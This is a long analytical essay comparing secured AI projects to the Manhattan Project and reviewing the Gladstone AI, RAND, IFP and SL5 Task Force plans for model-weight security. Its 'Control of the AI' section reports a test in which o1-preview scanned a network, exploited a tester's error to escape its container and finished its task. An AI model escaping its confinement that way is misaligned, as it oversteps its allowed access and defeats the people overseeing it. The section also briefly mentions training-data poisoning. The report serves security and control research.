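The objection also applies to private labs, which are building much the same thing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. The largest commercial data centres are as visible from space as a government compound would be, and a Chinese general who feared American superintelligence would have little reason to care whether a company or the government owned it. By their reasoning, any project that came close enough to superintelligence would provoke sabotage. If so, a private lab would face the same danger with weaker defences.

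A government project may still alarm China more than a company selling a chatbot, because rivals judge intentions as well as capabilities, and the commission's language came close to announcing a national bid for supremacy. Poor security may also reassure China, since it has less need to destroy the data centre where a model was trained if its spies can copy the model. But the United States would lose its lead, and China could not count on stealing the right model in time. I would not expect either government to accept this arrangement as a policy, even if both have in effect tolerated it.

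A defender of isolation can also doubt that China would carry out the threat. Bombing a data centre in Nevada would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Before ordering it, Chinese leaders would have to believe that superintelligence was close, know which site mattered, and expect the strike to achieve more than a delay. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence over racing, but still expects deterrence to slow progress without stopping it permanently. On this view, the United States could isolate its project and gamble that nobody would dare to attack. The gamble might well succeed, but failure could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

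Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not it was official policy, and that governments can only choose how stable to make the situation. This is plausible for a project that is visibly about to succeed, but less convincing for the years before, when nobody can tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary commercial one. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, took a more aggressive position in 2025, arguing that securing a project would also require offensive operations against rivals.

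A guarded site therefore need not be an attempt at a monopoly. The United States could in principle protect its models at the level of state secrets while letting China verify some facts about what it was training. The two aims conflict in practice, because a classified facility is meant to keep out visitors such as inspectors.

### How secret Los Alamos was

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, is the important part of the Manhattan Project for security, though most people who call for an AI version have the project's speed and size in mind. The army opened the laboratory in 1943 on a remote mesa, behind fences and guards. Residents' mail went to a post office box in Santa Fe, and censors read it. Security officers monitored telephone calls, and the most famous physicists travelled under false names (Niels Bohr was "Nicholas Baker"). General Leslie Groves, who ran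 the project, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. Most workers at the uranium and plutonium plants in Tennessee and Washington State did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

Los Alamos was partly an exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought the scientists could not solve the problem in time without talking to one another, and got Groves to accept a regular colloquium where senior staff discussed the laboratory's work. A secure AI project would be in the same position if its researchers needed to combine ideas from several compartments.

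The Soviet Union had at least four sources at the laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British delegation, gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, the month before the first test. The others were Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist; David Greenglass, an army machinist; and Oscar Seborer, an engineer whose spying became public only in 2019. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. All four sources had authorized access to the laboratory, so thicker walls or an air gap would have made no difference.

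The secrecy did keep Germany and Japan from finding out what Los Alamos was doing. British files already contained reports of Fuchs's communist past, so a modern clearance investigation might well have excluded him. Even with the design, the Soviets needed four years to build a bomb, largely because they had to produce the plutonium. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved them one or two years. The comparison is most worrying for AI on this point, because a thief who has a model's weights doesn't have to produce anything like plutonium before using them.

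An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that secrecy also suppressed dissent among the Manhattan Project's scientists and kept them working after the German threat had largely gone. In July 1945, about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Researchers in a classified AI project who thought a model was unsafe might have the same trouble getting a warning out.

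### Where the comparison breaks down

The US government was the only customer for the atomic bomb, whereas AI companies depend on selling their models to the public. The wartime government could also gather most of the country's relevant physicists into one effort. Today several American companies compete at the frontier, with Chinese companies not far behind, so moving one lab into a secure facility would not affect the others.

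Selling a model also lets rivals copy some of its capabilities without stealing the weights, by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Security at the training site cannot prevent this if the finished model is then sold. The Manhattan Project did not face this problem because a bomb does not produce answers that a rival could use to build another.

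Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects more generally to the nuclear arms race analogy. Everyone knows that the superpowers managed the arms race and that the West won the Cold War. People who invoke it in an uncertain moment therefore get some comfort along with the alarm, and he considers that comfort misleading.

The comparison has nevertheless become standard in Washington. Gibbons notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She argues that three parts of the nuclear analogy need more scrutiny: the Manhattan Project framing, safety, and command and control. She also argues that the government needs time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, but a race for a single decisive weapon leaves little of either.

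Gibbons accepts one part of the analogy, the danger of giving a single person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people might later use to harm millions, though not within half an hour, as a missile could. This is a fair argument against leaving such decisions to chief executives, but a weak one for a Manhattan Project, which could hand those decisions to the president.

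## Gladstone AI's 2025 plan for a secured superintelligence project

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose consultancy Gladstone AI advises the US government on AI and national security, spent about a year studying how to build the kind of project Aschenbrenner and the USCC had in mind. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the USCC had worked this out in any detail. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published in April 2025, sets out what it would take to build superintelligence without China stealing it or wrecking the site.

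Gladstone already had contacts inside the labs. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the State Department commissioned a report on AI risks from the four-person firm in November 2022, and the firm interviewed more than 200 people for it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone had found minimal security at the labs and people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision.

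### A year of interviews

For the new report, the brothers interviewed over 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, lab researchers and executives, former state hackers, constitutional lawyers, and data centre designers and builders. In November 2024, they also joined a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals visiting a data centre that housed AI computers for a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large cloud data centres). The operators assessed the building as saboteurs would, wanting to know who had made the fire alarms and which construction company had built it.

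Almost all the witnesses are anonymous, and the brothers blacked out many passages before publication, leaving gaps of random length. They told Perrigo, who covered the report for TIME in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that an unredacted version had circulated in the White House.

Testimony of this kind can show that a weakness exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the weakness is. If someone who has planned sabotage for a living finds a cheap way to shut down a building, that one visit refutes the owner's belief that it is safe. The brothers describe only one such visit, although Edouard Harris later said that the problems existed at practically every data centre. Many of the witnesses were also likely to find fault, such as former lab employees worried about security and professionals trained to break into things. The brothers seldom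 say how many interviewees agreed on a point, and readers cannot check what they removed.

Some of Gladstone AI's figures are also inconsistent. In the report, they value the site they visited at about $2 billion, but in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, they value it at $10 billion. The podcast transcript also gives the cost of an attack on the site as $30, presumably a slip for $30,000. The numbers are rough, but these discrepancies don't undermine the main findings.

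### Chinese parts in the power supply and the servers

Harris and Harris argue that guarding a data centre does not protect it from sabotage through equipment an adversary made. They write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations, which convert grid power for a data centre's use, contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. Chinese manufacturers also dominate the supply of some cooling and electrical parts, and data centre operators told them that certain parts have no supplier outside China.

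Gladstone AI states as fact that someone has installed back-door electronics in Chinese-made transformers. It links to a Christian Broadcasting Network story, which is weak support for such a serious claim. A month later, Reuters reported that unexplained communication devices had been found in Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not find out how many devices officials had examined. The security technologist Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo". The same criticism applies to the transformer claim. An investigator could photograph a hidden radio and publish the picture, so relying on anonymous sources is less excusable here than in a story about a spy.

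China could also do harm by shipping parts late, without hiding any device in them. The brothers expected delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers to "lengthen mysteriously" as China kept the equipment for its own data centres. In January 2025 China had announced AI investment of a trillion yuan, about $137 billion at the official exchange rate and twice that in local purchasing power. The argument about delays does not depend on secret evidence, but it is hard to test because, as the brothers admit, a deliberate delay would look just like an ordinary shortage. American data centre builders were already waiting years for some parts.

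Inside the servers, the brothers worry most about the baseboard management controller, a small chip on the main circuit board that monitors temperature, power and memory errors. It keeps working when the server is switched off, and it can read the low-level software that connects the hardware to the operating system. An attacker who controlled it would therefore operate at a lower level than most of the server's other defences. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of these chips, and the brothers assume that Chinese intelligence is already targeting it. They want the US government to guarantee purchases of an American replacement simple enough for outsiders to audit.

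The AI chips mostly come from another Taiwanese company, TSMC. The brothers estimate that TSMC's Arizona factory could produce the equivalent of about 11.5 million Nvidia H100 chips a year if it stopped making iPhone chips. But a chip also needs packaging, the step that joins it to its memory and power connections, and TSMC did almost all of that in Taiwan. A new packaging plant in Arizona was not due until 2028. An invasion of Taiwan would cut off the supply. A hacker who got into the right network there could also alter a chip's built-in software before it reached a guarded American site.

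Inspecting parts on arrival helps, but the brothers consider it inadequate against a country that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control everything from the mine to final assembly. They accept that moving production to the United States or its allies would take years. So a site begun in 2025 would either contain Chinese parts or open too late for the training runs it was meant to protect. They mention a possible workaround but redact it from the public version.

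### A cheap way to close a $2 billion site

On the visit, a former special forces operator estimated that a strike costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of the data centre. When the brothers asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." His answer is among the best evidence they have, because he had no reason to make his own site look weak. The brothers do not describe the method of attack, because the interviewees asked them not to.

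Simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack, and the brothers estimate that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, less than 0.05% of the site's value. The finding is alarming, but it supports a building rule or a condition of insurance at least as well as a national project. Other weaknesses would cost more to repair, partly because replacement parts take years to arrive.

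RAND's five security levels cover the theft of model weights but not sabotage. Harris and Harris argue that the two threats are inseparable in a race. If a rival destroyed the only secure data centre, the lab would have to stop work or move to one that was easier to steal from. They add that this would not hold if two countries only wanted to stop each other. A country that lost its data centre could then wait, since keeping a safe copy of the weights is fairly easy.

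### Emissions

The brothers watched a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the design of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it. This is direct evidence that power consumption can reveal information about a model, but the model was small, and learning a model's design is much less than learning its weights.

Researchers had generally thought that stray signals carried too little data to reveal weights, and that a spy would use them to pick up something short, such as a decryption key. The brothers think it plausible that a foreign intelligence service could extract weights directly from such signals "under certain conditions", but they redact their reasons.

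On the podcast, Edouard Harris described a more ordinary risk. Someone plants malicious software on an air-gapped machine, and the software makes the memory emit a pattern of radio signals that a visitor on the other side of the wall picks up with a receiver. One defence is to leave several feet between the servers and the walls, but a data hall may be too small for that.

### The people in the labs

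A senior researcher told the brothers that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion of lab employees were Chinese nationals. According to former intelligence officers, China's Ministry of State Security pressures people of Chinese descent, including some American citizens, through their relatives and property in China. The pressure starts small, perhaps with a relative's medical care or career, and can go as far as imprisoning family members.

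As an illustration, a former national security executive told the brothers about a power cut at Berkeley, when Chinese students panicked because they were about to miss a compulsory check-in. The executive had heard the story from counterintelligence officers, who had heard it from a dormitory assistant. The story may well be true, but it is about students and does not show that any lab researcher passed on secrets.

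The evidence about the labs' own security practices is closer to first-hand. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws, one that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee take weights off the servers unnoticed. He said that management knew about both and left them unfixed for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that it was unclear what the claims referred to and that they "appear outdated", but in that response it did not deny that the flaws had existed. The brothers acknowledge that security at the labs had improved somewhat in the previous year, but they still think every leading lab has almost certainly been penetrated.

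Gladstone AI blames a preference for speed over security that goes back to the labs' beginnings. One former OpenAI researcher disagreed about the motive. He guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger but had calculated that the government would impose a minor penalty at most, while a slower lab would lose the race. His explanation is close to Aschenbrenner's tragedy of the commons, and it suggests that briefing executives on the threat would not be enough to change their behaviour.

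### Why they want a new building

The brothers say that several teams were studying whether owners could upgrade existing data centres to the necessary standard, and that the teams' preliminary answer was no. They do not name the teams or describe the work. They also argue that shielding and server spacing must be planned before construction starts, and that a finished building is already full of equipment from unvetted suppliers.

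Edouard Harris put the point less absolutely on the podcast, saying that an owner could create the missing space by knocking down and redesigning the facility. So "impossible" here means something closer to "about as much work as starting again". *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a still milder claim, that building security in at the outset is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes necessary. The brothers themselves write that if the government recognised the need late, it would have no choice but to retrofit key sites urgently, which suggests that a retrofit would then be worth having even though it is a poor substitute.

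If Gladstone AI is right, the choice is urgent because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on buildings that could never house a secure project. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that dozens of sites could become "essentially stranded assets". That overstates the problem, since a data centre unfit for superintelligence can still run ordinary AI services. The report makes the same point when it defends the cost of new infrastructure even if superintelligence turns out to be decades away.

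One AI security expert who often works with the labs told the brothers that the next generation of models might already need SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state agencies. He thought reaching it would take at least 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment", so a lab that started on the day of publication would have finished between late 2026 and spring 2027 at the earliest. This estimate is his alone, and it assumes the conditions of early 2025, without emergency powers or special funding. He also thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres, and several specialists in physical and personnel security agreed.

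Lab researchers had told the brothers that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. The brothers therefore wrote that the United States might need to break ground on a secure gigawatt-scale data centre within months. The software forecast was fairly good, given how much of the leading labs' code AI was writing by 2026. Superintelligence may not follow as quickly, and the brothers do not promise that it will.

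### The design

Harris and Harris want to build the project on undeveloped land far from cities, for example in the middle of the country, where spies would find it harder to watch and an attack would kill fewer bystanders. They also want to move the research to secure premises along with the computers, because a microphone aimed at a San Francisco office could pick up a valuable method.

They do not expect the site to stay hidden, since everyone they asked agreed that it would use too much power. Splitting the work among smaller sites would not solve the problem, because intelligence specialists considered the cables between them too easy to tap. They propose large gas turbines for electricity. If the government waived environmental rules, they think the turbines could supply 3 to 5 gigawatts at one site, enough for about two million H100 chips. Energy Department officials had told them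 in December 2024 that one gigawatt in one place was the limit for the next couple of years. The brothers' best guess is that the officials were counting only low-carbon sources.

The plan does not call for underground data centres, though they would make the site safer. When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, assumed it did, Jeremie Harris corrected him, and Harris's brother explained that building a data centre inside a mountain was too much work for the time available.

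**Staff.** The brothers want intense vetting, continuous monitoring and inspections of personal phones and laptops, but they consider the government's clearance process too slow. It also misses useful evidence, such as material on the dark web, and one expert told them it can overlook a criminal record when someone moves to another county. They propose that private companies check backgrounds instead, and that an executive order link the results to a person's access and let labs dismiss those who fail. For foreign researchers, they would expand an existing programme that helps the national laboratories hire from abroad.

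Private vetting would save months, but it creates a problem that Gladstone AI's plan does not resolve. Under current rules, only a government agency can give someone access to compartmented intelligence. Researchers with only private vetting could work on the model, but intelligence officers could not show them the classified evidence about who was attacking it. Unless the executive order changed those rules, some staff on the site could see that evidence and others could not.

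Under Gladstone's plan, the NSA and its counterparts would be involved from the earliest design stage, including the design of the AI chips. Gladstone argues that companies cannot defend against methods they have never heard of, and that the standards for limiting electromagnetic emissions are classified. It also wants the government to begin regular threat briefings for the labs immediately, and to check the outside software that AI researchers depend on, as it already does for military systems.

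**Offensive counterintelligence.** The brothers reject the idea of a perfectly secure facility. Every leading operator they interviewed thought that defenders had to go after their attackers, and the brothers want the project to disrupt Chinese AI work from the first day. They still see value in imperfect defenses. On the podcast, Edouard Harris said that strong security forces an attacker to use more people and equipment, which makes the attack easier to detect and trace. The United States could then retaliate, and that prospect would deter the next attempt.

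This resembles the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and the brothers had discussed parts of the report with Hendrycks. They disagree with him about stopping at a security level close to SL3, because intelligence officials told them that states often train and equip criminals and terrorists, so a defence designed to stop criminals may still face a state's tools.

The offensive part of the plan, which includes sabotaging Chinese data centres, is the most dangerous. The brothers accept that it could lead to escalation, but reply that a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke China as well. That reply does not show that sabotage would make anyone safer. The brothers also blacked out much of their account of how to carry it out.

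**Control of the AI.** An air gap also has to contain the model inside it. In one test, OpenAI's o1-preview found that the software it was supposed to attack had not started. It scanned the network, found a mistake the testers had made, and used it to escape its container and finish the task. The brothers asked 12 current or former lab researchers about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and typical answers ranged from 10% to 80%. The brothers want separate leaders for strategy, security and control to sign off on major training runs, and an official for AI control who reports to the project's head. Researchers would have legal protection for contradicting their managers, which might make dissent easier inside a secret project.

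### Who would own it and who would pay

After talking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, the brothers concluded that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. The department has run supercomputers, though few of the kind that train AI, and it knows about infrastructure, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that the government would run such a project well from day to day. AI research moves too fast and requires quick bets on people and equipment. The brothers therefore limit the department to general supervision and close monitoring of security, AI control and the chain of command. The labs would do the research in a public-private partnership.

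Private investors and the government would split the funding. Investors would keep paying for more capable AI, since the largest cloud companies were already expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. In return they would get profits from any model the project judged safe to sell, and perhaps tax advantages. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which earn investors nothing. Gladstone wants Congress to provide this money without a yearly expiry date, so that a budget dispute could not freeze the project. It doubts that Congress would pay for the whole project before a frightening demonstration of AI, and by then it would be too late to build securely.

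The plan assumes that only the government knows enough about foreign intelligence services to protect the project, but that the government would be bad at running it. The brothers would therefore put the state in charge of security and the companies in charge of research. This division works for fences and searches for hidden devices, but it is hard to maintain elsewhere because many security decisions are also decisions about research, such as who may join a team, which software it may use and whether two groups may compare results. An official with the final say on all of these would be running the project day to day, whatever the terms of the contract. If the companies had the final say, the preference for speed that the brothers complain about would return. The brothers recognise this difficulty and ask for a dedicated function to balance security, control and progress under "competent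 operators", but they do not say whether those operators would answer to the department or to the labs.

Investors' returns would depend on officials agreeing that a model was safe to sell, and officials would be most reluctant to release the most valuable models.

The report's own evidence for the government's competence is also mixed. The brothers describe a clearance system that misses criminal records and an Energy Department team that, in their view, badly underestimated how fast anyone could supply power. As an example of Russian skill, they link to an article on the 2020 hack of the nuclear weapons agency, which is part of the department they would put in charge.

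### Plan or warning

Perrigo describes the report as hawkish in tone but neither for nor against a national project. The brothers say the same. Edouard Harris said on the podcast that they began the work after reading *Situational Awareness*. They were unsure whether such a project was wise but convinced that someone should think it through in advance. They are less neutral about the race with China. In the executive summary, they call a world in which China builds superintelligence first "far worse" than the expense and disruption of their recommendations, and they urge the United States to start building secure facilities "yesterday".

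Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supported their view of the threat. He told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked into Nvidia's intellectual property and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable. Labenz also accepted much of the evidence, but he thought the United States should avoid the project and try to rebuild trust with China, however poor the odds. He was concerned that the project had so many security flaws to fix, involved so much surveillance of staff and put so much power in a few hands. He said that monitoring researchers' calls and keeping them on site would make America more like China.

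On surveillance, Edouard Harris cited the Manhattan Project's censors but conceded that they had not stopped Fuchs. Jeremie Harris called the Chinese people the greatest victims of their government's pressure, and said the argument about insiders could, at its extreme, lead to something like the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. He added that automation would help because a project with fewer human researchers has fewer people to recruit as spies, but acknowledged that it would also leave more of the work to systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

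The brothers answered that no agreement to cooperate could work until each side could verify what the other's chips were doing. They said the tamper-proof hardware this would require was years away, and the experts they had consulted doubted that it could withstand a state with full control of the chips. Edouard Harris still thought the research was worth a few billion dollars. The brothers would spend far more on a data centre that can keep China out, and Labenz could reasonably reply that the same expert doubts apply to it.

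Labenz said he had read the report as a warning, while other people had asked Gladstone why it was promoting a superintelligence project. Edouard Harris compared the report to a Rorschach test. He concluded that most of the measures should go ahead with or without a national project, because China could steal from five private projects as easily as from one public one. This makes the recommendations more useful, but it also weakens the case for a single project, since a private lab could adopt many of them if the government supplied the intelligence and some of the money.

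## Plans to reach the same security while the labs stay private

Many of Gladstone AI's recommendations would work as well in a private lab as in a state project, and several security researchers have been making plans that keep the labs private. They want American labs to reach SL5, the security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The government would help, and in one version would own the buildings, but the labs would still compete with each other and belong to their shareholders.

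### What RAND asked of the labs

These plans go back to RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND addressed its advice to the labs and left government policy to others.

Much of the advice aims to reduce what a lab has to guard. A lab should limit the copies of the weights and cut the number of people with access to them. Those who remain should work through an interface that lets them use the model without copying the weights. At the higher security levels, hardware also limits how fast data can leave. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and its only outgoing link carries 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for dozens of pages of text every second, but a thief would need about 230 days to copy the whole model.

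RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would prevent much theft without hindering anyone, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work. The interviewees agreed far more about confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, but the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

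*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is more specific than RAND about the government help that SL5 would require. It estimates that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. The government would provide secure sites with classified protections, counterintelligence against infiltrators, and test attacks using methods that only intelligence agencies have.

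This argument is convincing for counterintelligence and the test attacks, because a company cannot buy the NSA's knowledge. It is less convincing for the sites, because a company can disconnect a cluster from outside networks, shield a building and hire guards, although it cannot give the finished facility classified status.

### A national sprint

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a two-to-three-year government programme with work in five areas. The National Security Council and the White House's science office would coordinate it. Nevo also gives tasks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

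| Area | Main tasks | Agencies named |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the labs' code and the outside code it relies on; rewrite insecure parts; prove important parts correct | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Share government anti-tamper technology; develop safer components; map the supply chain | NSF, DARPA, CISA, CAISI, Commerce |
| Personnel | Screen staff; control access to weights and methods; protect staff from threats | CISA, DCSA, CAISI |
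| Facilities | Study feasibility; run pilots; build full-scale SL5 data centres | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Commerce, CAISI |
| Security operations | Attack the labs' systems every quarter as a test; collect and share intelligence on threats | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

The full-scale data centres would need "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo gives no figure for the other four areas, some of which would be cheap by comparison. The government would own the data centres and run them through partnerships with companies, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. His plan is therefore less private than it first appears, and it calls for government ownership of the facilities, which Gladstone's public-private partnership did not require. But it does not merge the labs or give them a common goal of building superintelligence.

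Construction would come last. Officials would first study whether a secure site was feasible and whether they could convert an existing one. They would then build small pilots that ran finished models but did no pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In an emergency, a pilot could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after a lab had trained it.

Nevo wants the country to spend the first few years developing the tools for SL5, with the option of using them but no need to use them all at once, so the programme would not in itself slow AI down. He adds that each measure would be worth taking even if the White House never coordinated the rest. This makes the plan easier to start than a Manhattan Project. But it also means that the figure of two to three years is misleading for anyone who wants a secure place to train a model, since a feasibility study and pilots would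 take up much of that time. The later paper with Gekker, on which Nevo is a senior author, allows at least five years.

### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is working on the same option from the industry's side. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner founded it in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, which Reiner runs. It had about 40 members that May, and a year after its founding the technical side alone had 100, drawn from the labs, data centre companies and government. The contributors it thanks include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse everything the group publishes.

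In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the goal was to make SL5 available to American labs within three years. She informally estimated that most frontier labs were then finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She doubted that the government's usual methods would suit the labs, because clearances took too long, strict compartments would hinder research too much, and many of the technical staff were not American citizens. She also said that none of the engineers wanted to move to a site in the desert.

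In March 2026 the group published version 0.1 of a standard. Thiergart and colleagues limited it to things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They hope to have these ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The standard has an outer network and inner zones called weight enclaves. Researchers use the outer network for development and experiments. It has no internet connection, but it can link several sites, including an office in San Francisco, through encrypted lines. The weights stay in the enclaves, each within a single building. Only code that the lab has tested and signed may run there, and nobody may write or try out code inside. A physical limit on outgoing data should stop the weights from leaving even if the other defences fail.

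Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives. This is awkward for a lab that wants to spread a training run over several data centres, because the sites must keep exchanging updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day by physical delivery. They concede that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule.

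The standard borrows heavily from the rules for SCIFs but removes the government's role. The company's own security chief accredits the rooms, and private vetting in five grades replaces security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues call the vetting the strongest feasible private approximation of the government's system, and they list whether it is good enough as an open question. A more awkward problem, which they do not discuss, is that the security chief works for a company that is in a hurry to use the rooms.

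They wrote the standard mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research. They argue that a model will by then earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers' questions. If so, disconnecting the model would cost the lab less than it does today, which partly answers the complaint that an air gap would cut off a lab's income. The lab would still have to pay for its chips until the research made money.

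### A secure site for running models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 site that engineers could build now with proven technology. In 2024, RAND was still asking for more research on how to run models at that level.

The site would hold a finished model and use it to answer queries. Engineers would divide the system into partitions, so that an intruder who took over one would not control the others. They would also use data diodes, connections that carry data in one direction only. A simple one is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so no software fault can make it send data backwards.

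Questions still have to get in and answers out, so an attacker would concentrate on the protocols that control this traffic. RAND wants engineers to verify these protocols formally, which means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification. Such proofs are much easier for small, simple components, so RAND keeps features to a minimum, down to the design of the circuits.

The result would be secure but inflexible, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but it would be a poor fit for a public chatbot. RAND says the next step is detailed design and prototyping, so "can be built today" means only that the necessary technology exists, not that a working site has held off a state's hackers.

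Training a model is harder to secure than running one. Researchers keep changing their code, inspecting the results and starting again, which they could not do on a system with fixed software. A finished model's weights can go into a secure site once and stay there, but during training the chips rewrite the weights continually and save copies in case of a crash. Training also takes in enormous amounts of outside data, where an attacker can plant material that makes the finished model misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening does not reliably catch a sophisticated attack of this kind.

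The chips are another difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial designs are not built to withstand physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add stronger protections, so a lab that wants them by 2028 has to request them early.

A secure inference site also protects only the copies inside it. If a lab trained the model on an ordinary cluster, a spy could take the weights before the lab delivered them. RAND warned more generally in 2024 that thieves could steal the weights from a less secure copy, however good the security was elsewhere.

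### How many people would have to move

Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers wanted a lab's researchers to work in secure premises. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that putting a whole lab in a SCIF was far from what anyone was suggesting. That is true of RAND's report but not of Aschenbrenner's proposal.

Nevo was thinking of the weights, which most staff never need to handle. An engineer who tests a model for mistakes only needs to send it questions and read the answers, and a salesperson does not need to use the model at all. With a good enough interface, a lab could keep its offices as they are and restrict only the few people who have to handle the weights. RAND's interviewees disagreed about how few people should have that access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unfeasible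 or unjustified.

RAND could keep the number low partly because its 2024 report covers the theft of weights but not the confidentiality of a model's design and source code. Its account of the research environment focuses on work with large trained models and excludes research on smaller ones. But researchers often test a new method on small models first because it is cheaper, so someone who has never had access to a frontier model's weights may know the lab's most valuable secret.

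Protecting that secret means restricting the people who know it. At the fourth of their five levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who include Nevo, would have staff report their relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and work remotely only from approved places. They would also ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, which would be easier for a lab that can run its own. At the fifth level, the work itself would move into secure locations. This is consistent with Nevo's 2025 remarks, which were about weights, while the later work is about methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that a lab could reasonably protect the two at different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

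The Task Force's draft leaves the choice open. Thiergart and colleagues say that which SCIF building rules apply depends on whether the lab is worried only about its weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, uncontrolled AI and stolen methods. Some of the draft's other rules are closer to Aschenbrenner's answer. Any place where someone can use the outer network must be a secured room, and only staff with the highest grade of vetting may enter one without an escort. Read literally, these rules would require a researcher in San Francisco to have either that grade or an escort to run an experiment on the network. This would affect most of a lab's researchers and is hard to reconcile with Thiergart's own concern for the speed of research.

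How many people to isolate therefore depends mainly on how much the methods are worth and how long they would stay secret anyway. Restricting everyone who knows a method may be worthwhile if it gives the lab several years' lead, but if competitors will work it out within months, the lab would disrupt its research to protect very little. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that defending against a state required strong, expensive measures, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense. Only one of the 20 workshop participants was an expert in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the threat than the damage to research.

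### Who would pay

The main objection to leaving SL5 to private labs is that they will not pay for it unless someone makes them. Nevo and Gekker largely accept this. Gekker and colleagues point out that each layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a back door in an AI system for use in a war, which would not hurt the company's profits until the war came. He also shares Aschenbrenner's worry about competition between the labs.

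Companies also judge for themselves what threatens the country. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the hacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. The company may well have been right, but an intelligence agency would have been better able to check.

Nevo's evidence about the labs' intentions is dated. When he wrote the essay, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's commitments for dangerous models included no concrete security measures. OpenAI has since taken its frontier training off the live internet without a law requiring it, so a lab will accept some restrictions voluntarily. But disconnecting a cluster is a much smaller commitment than building a shielded site and vetting everyone who enters it.

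Gekker and colleagues would have the government share the cost of security, promise contracts to labs that reach a given security level, or impose the same minimum on all labs. The government could also allow a lab to release certain models only if its security was good enough. Thiergart prefers rewards such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. These might appeal to a company waiting to build a data centre, but they would do less to encourage the parts of SL5 that burden staff.

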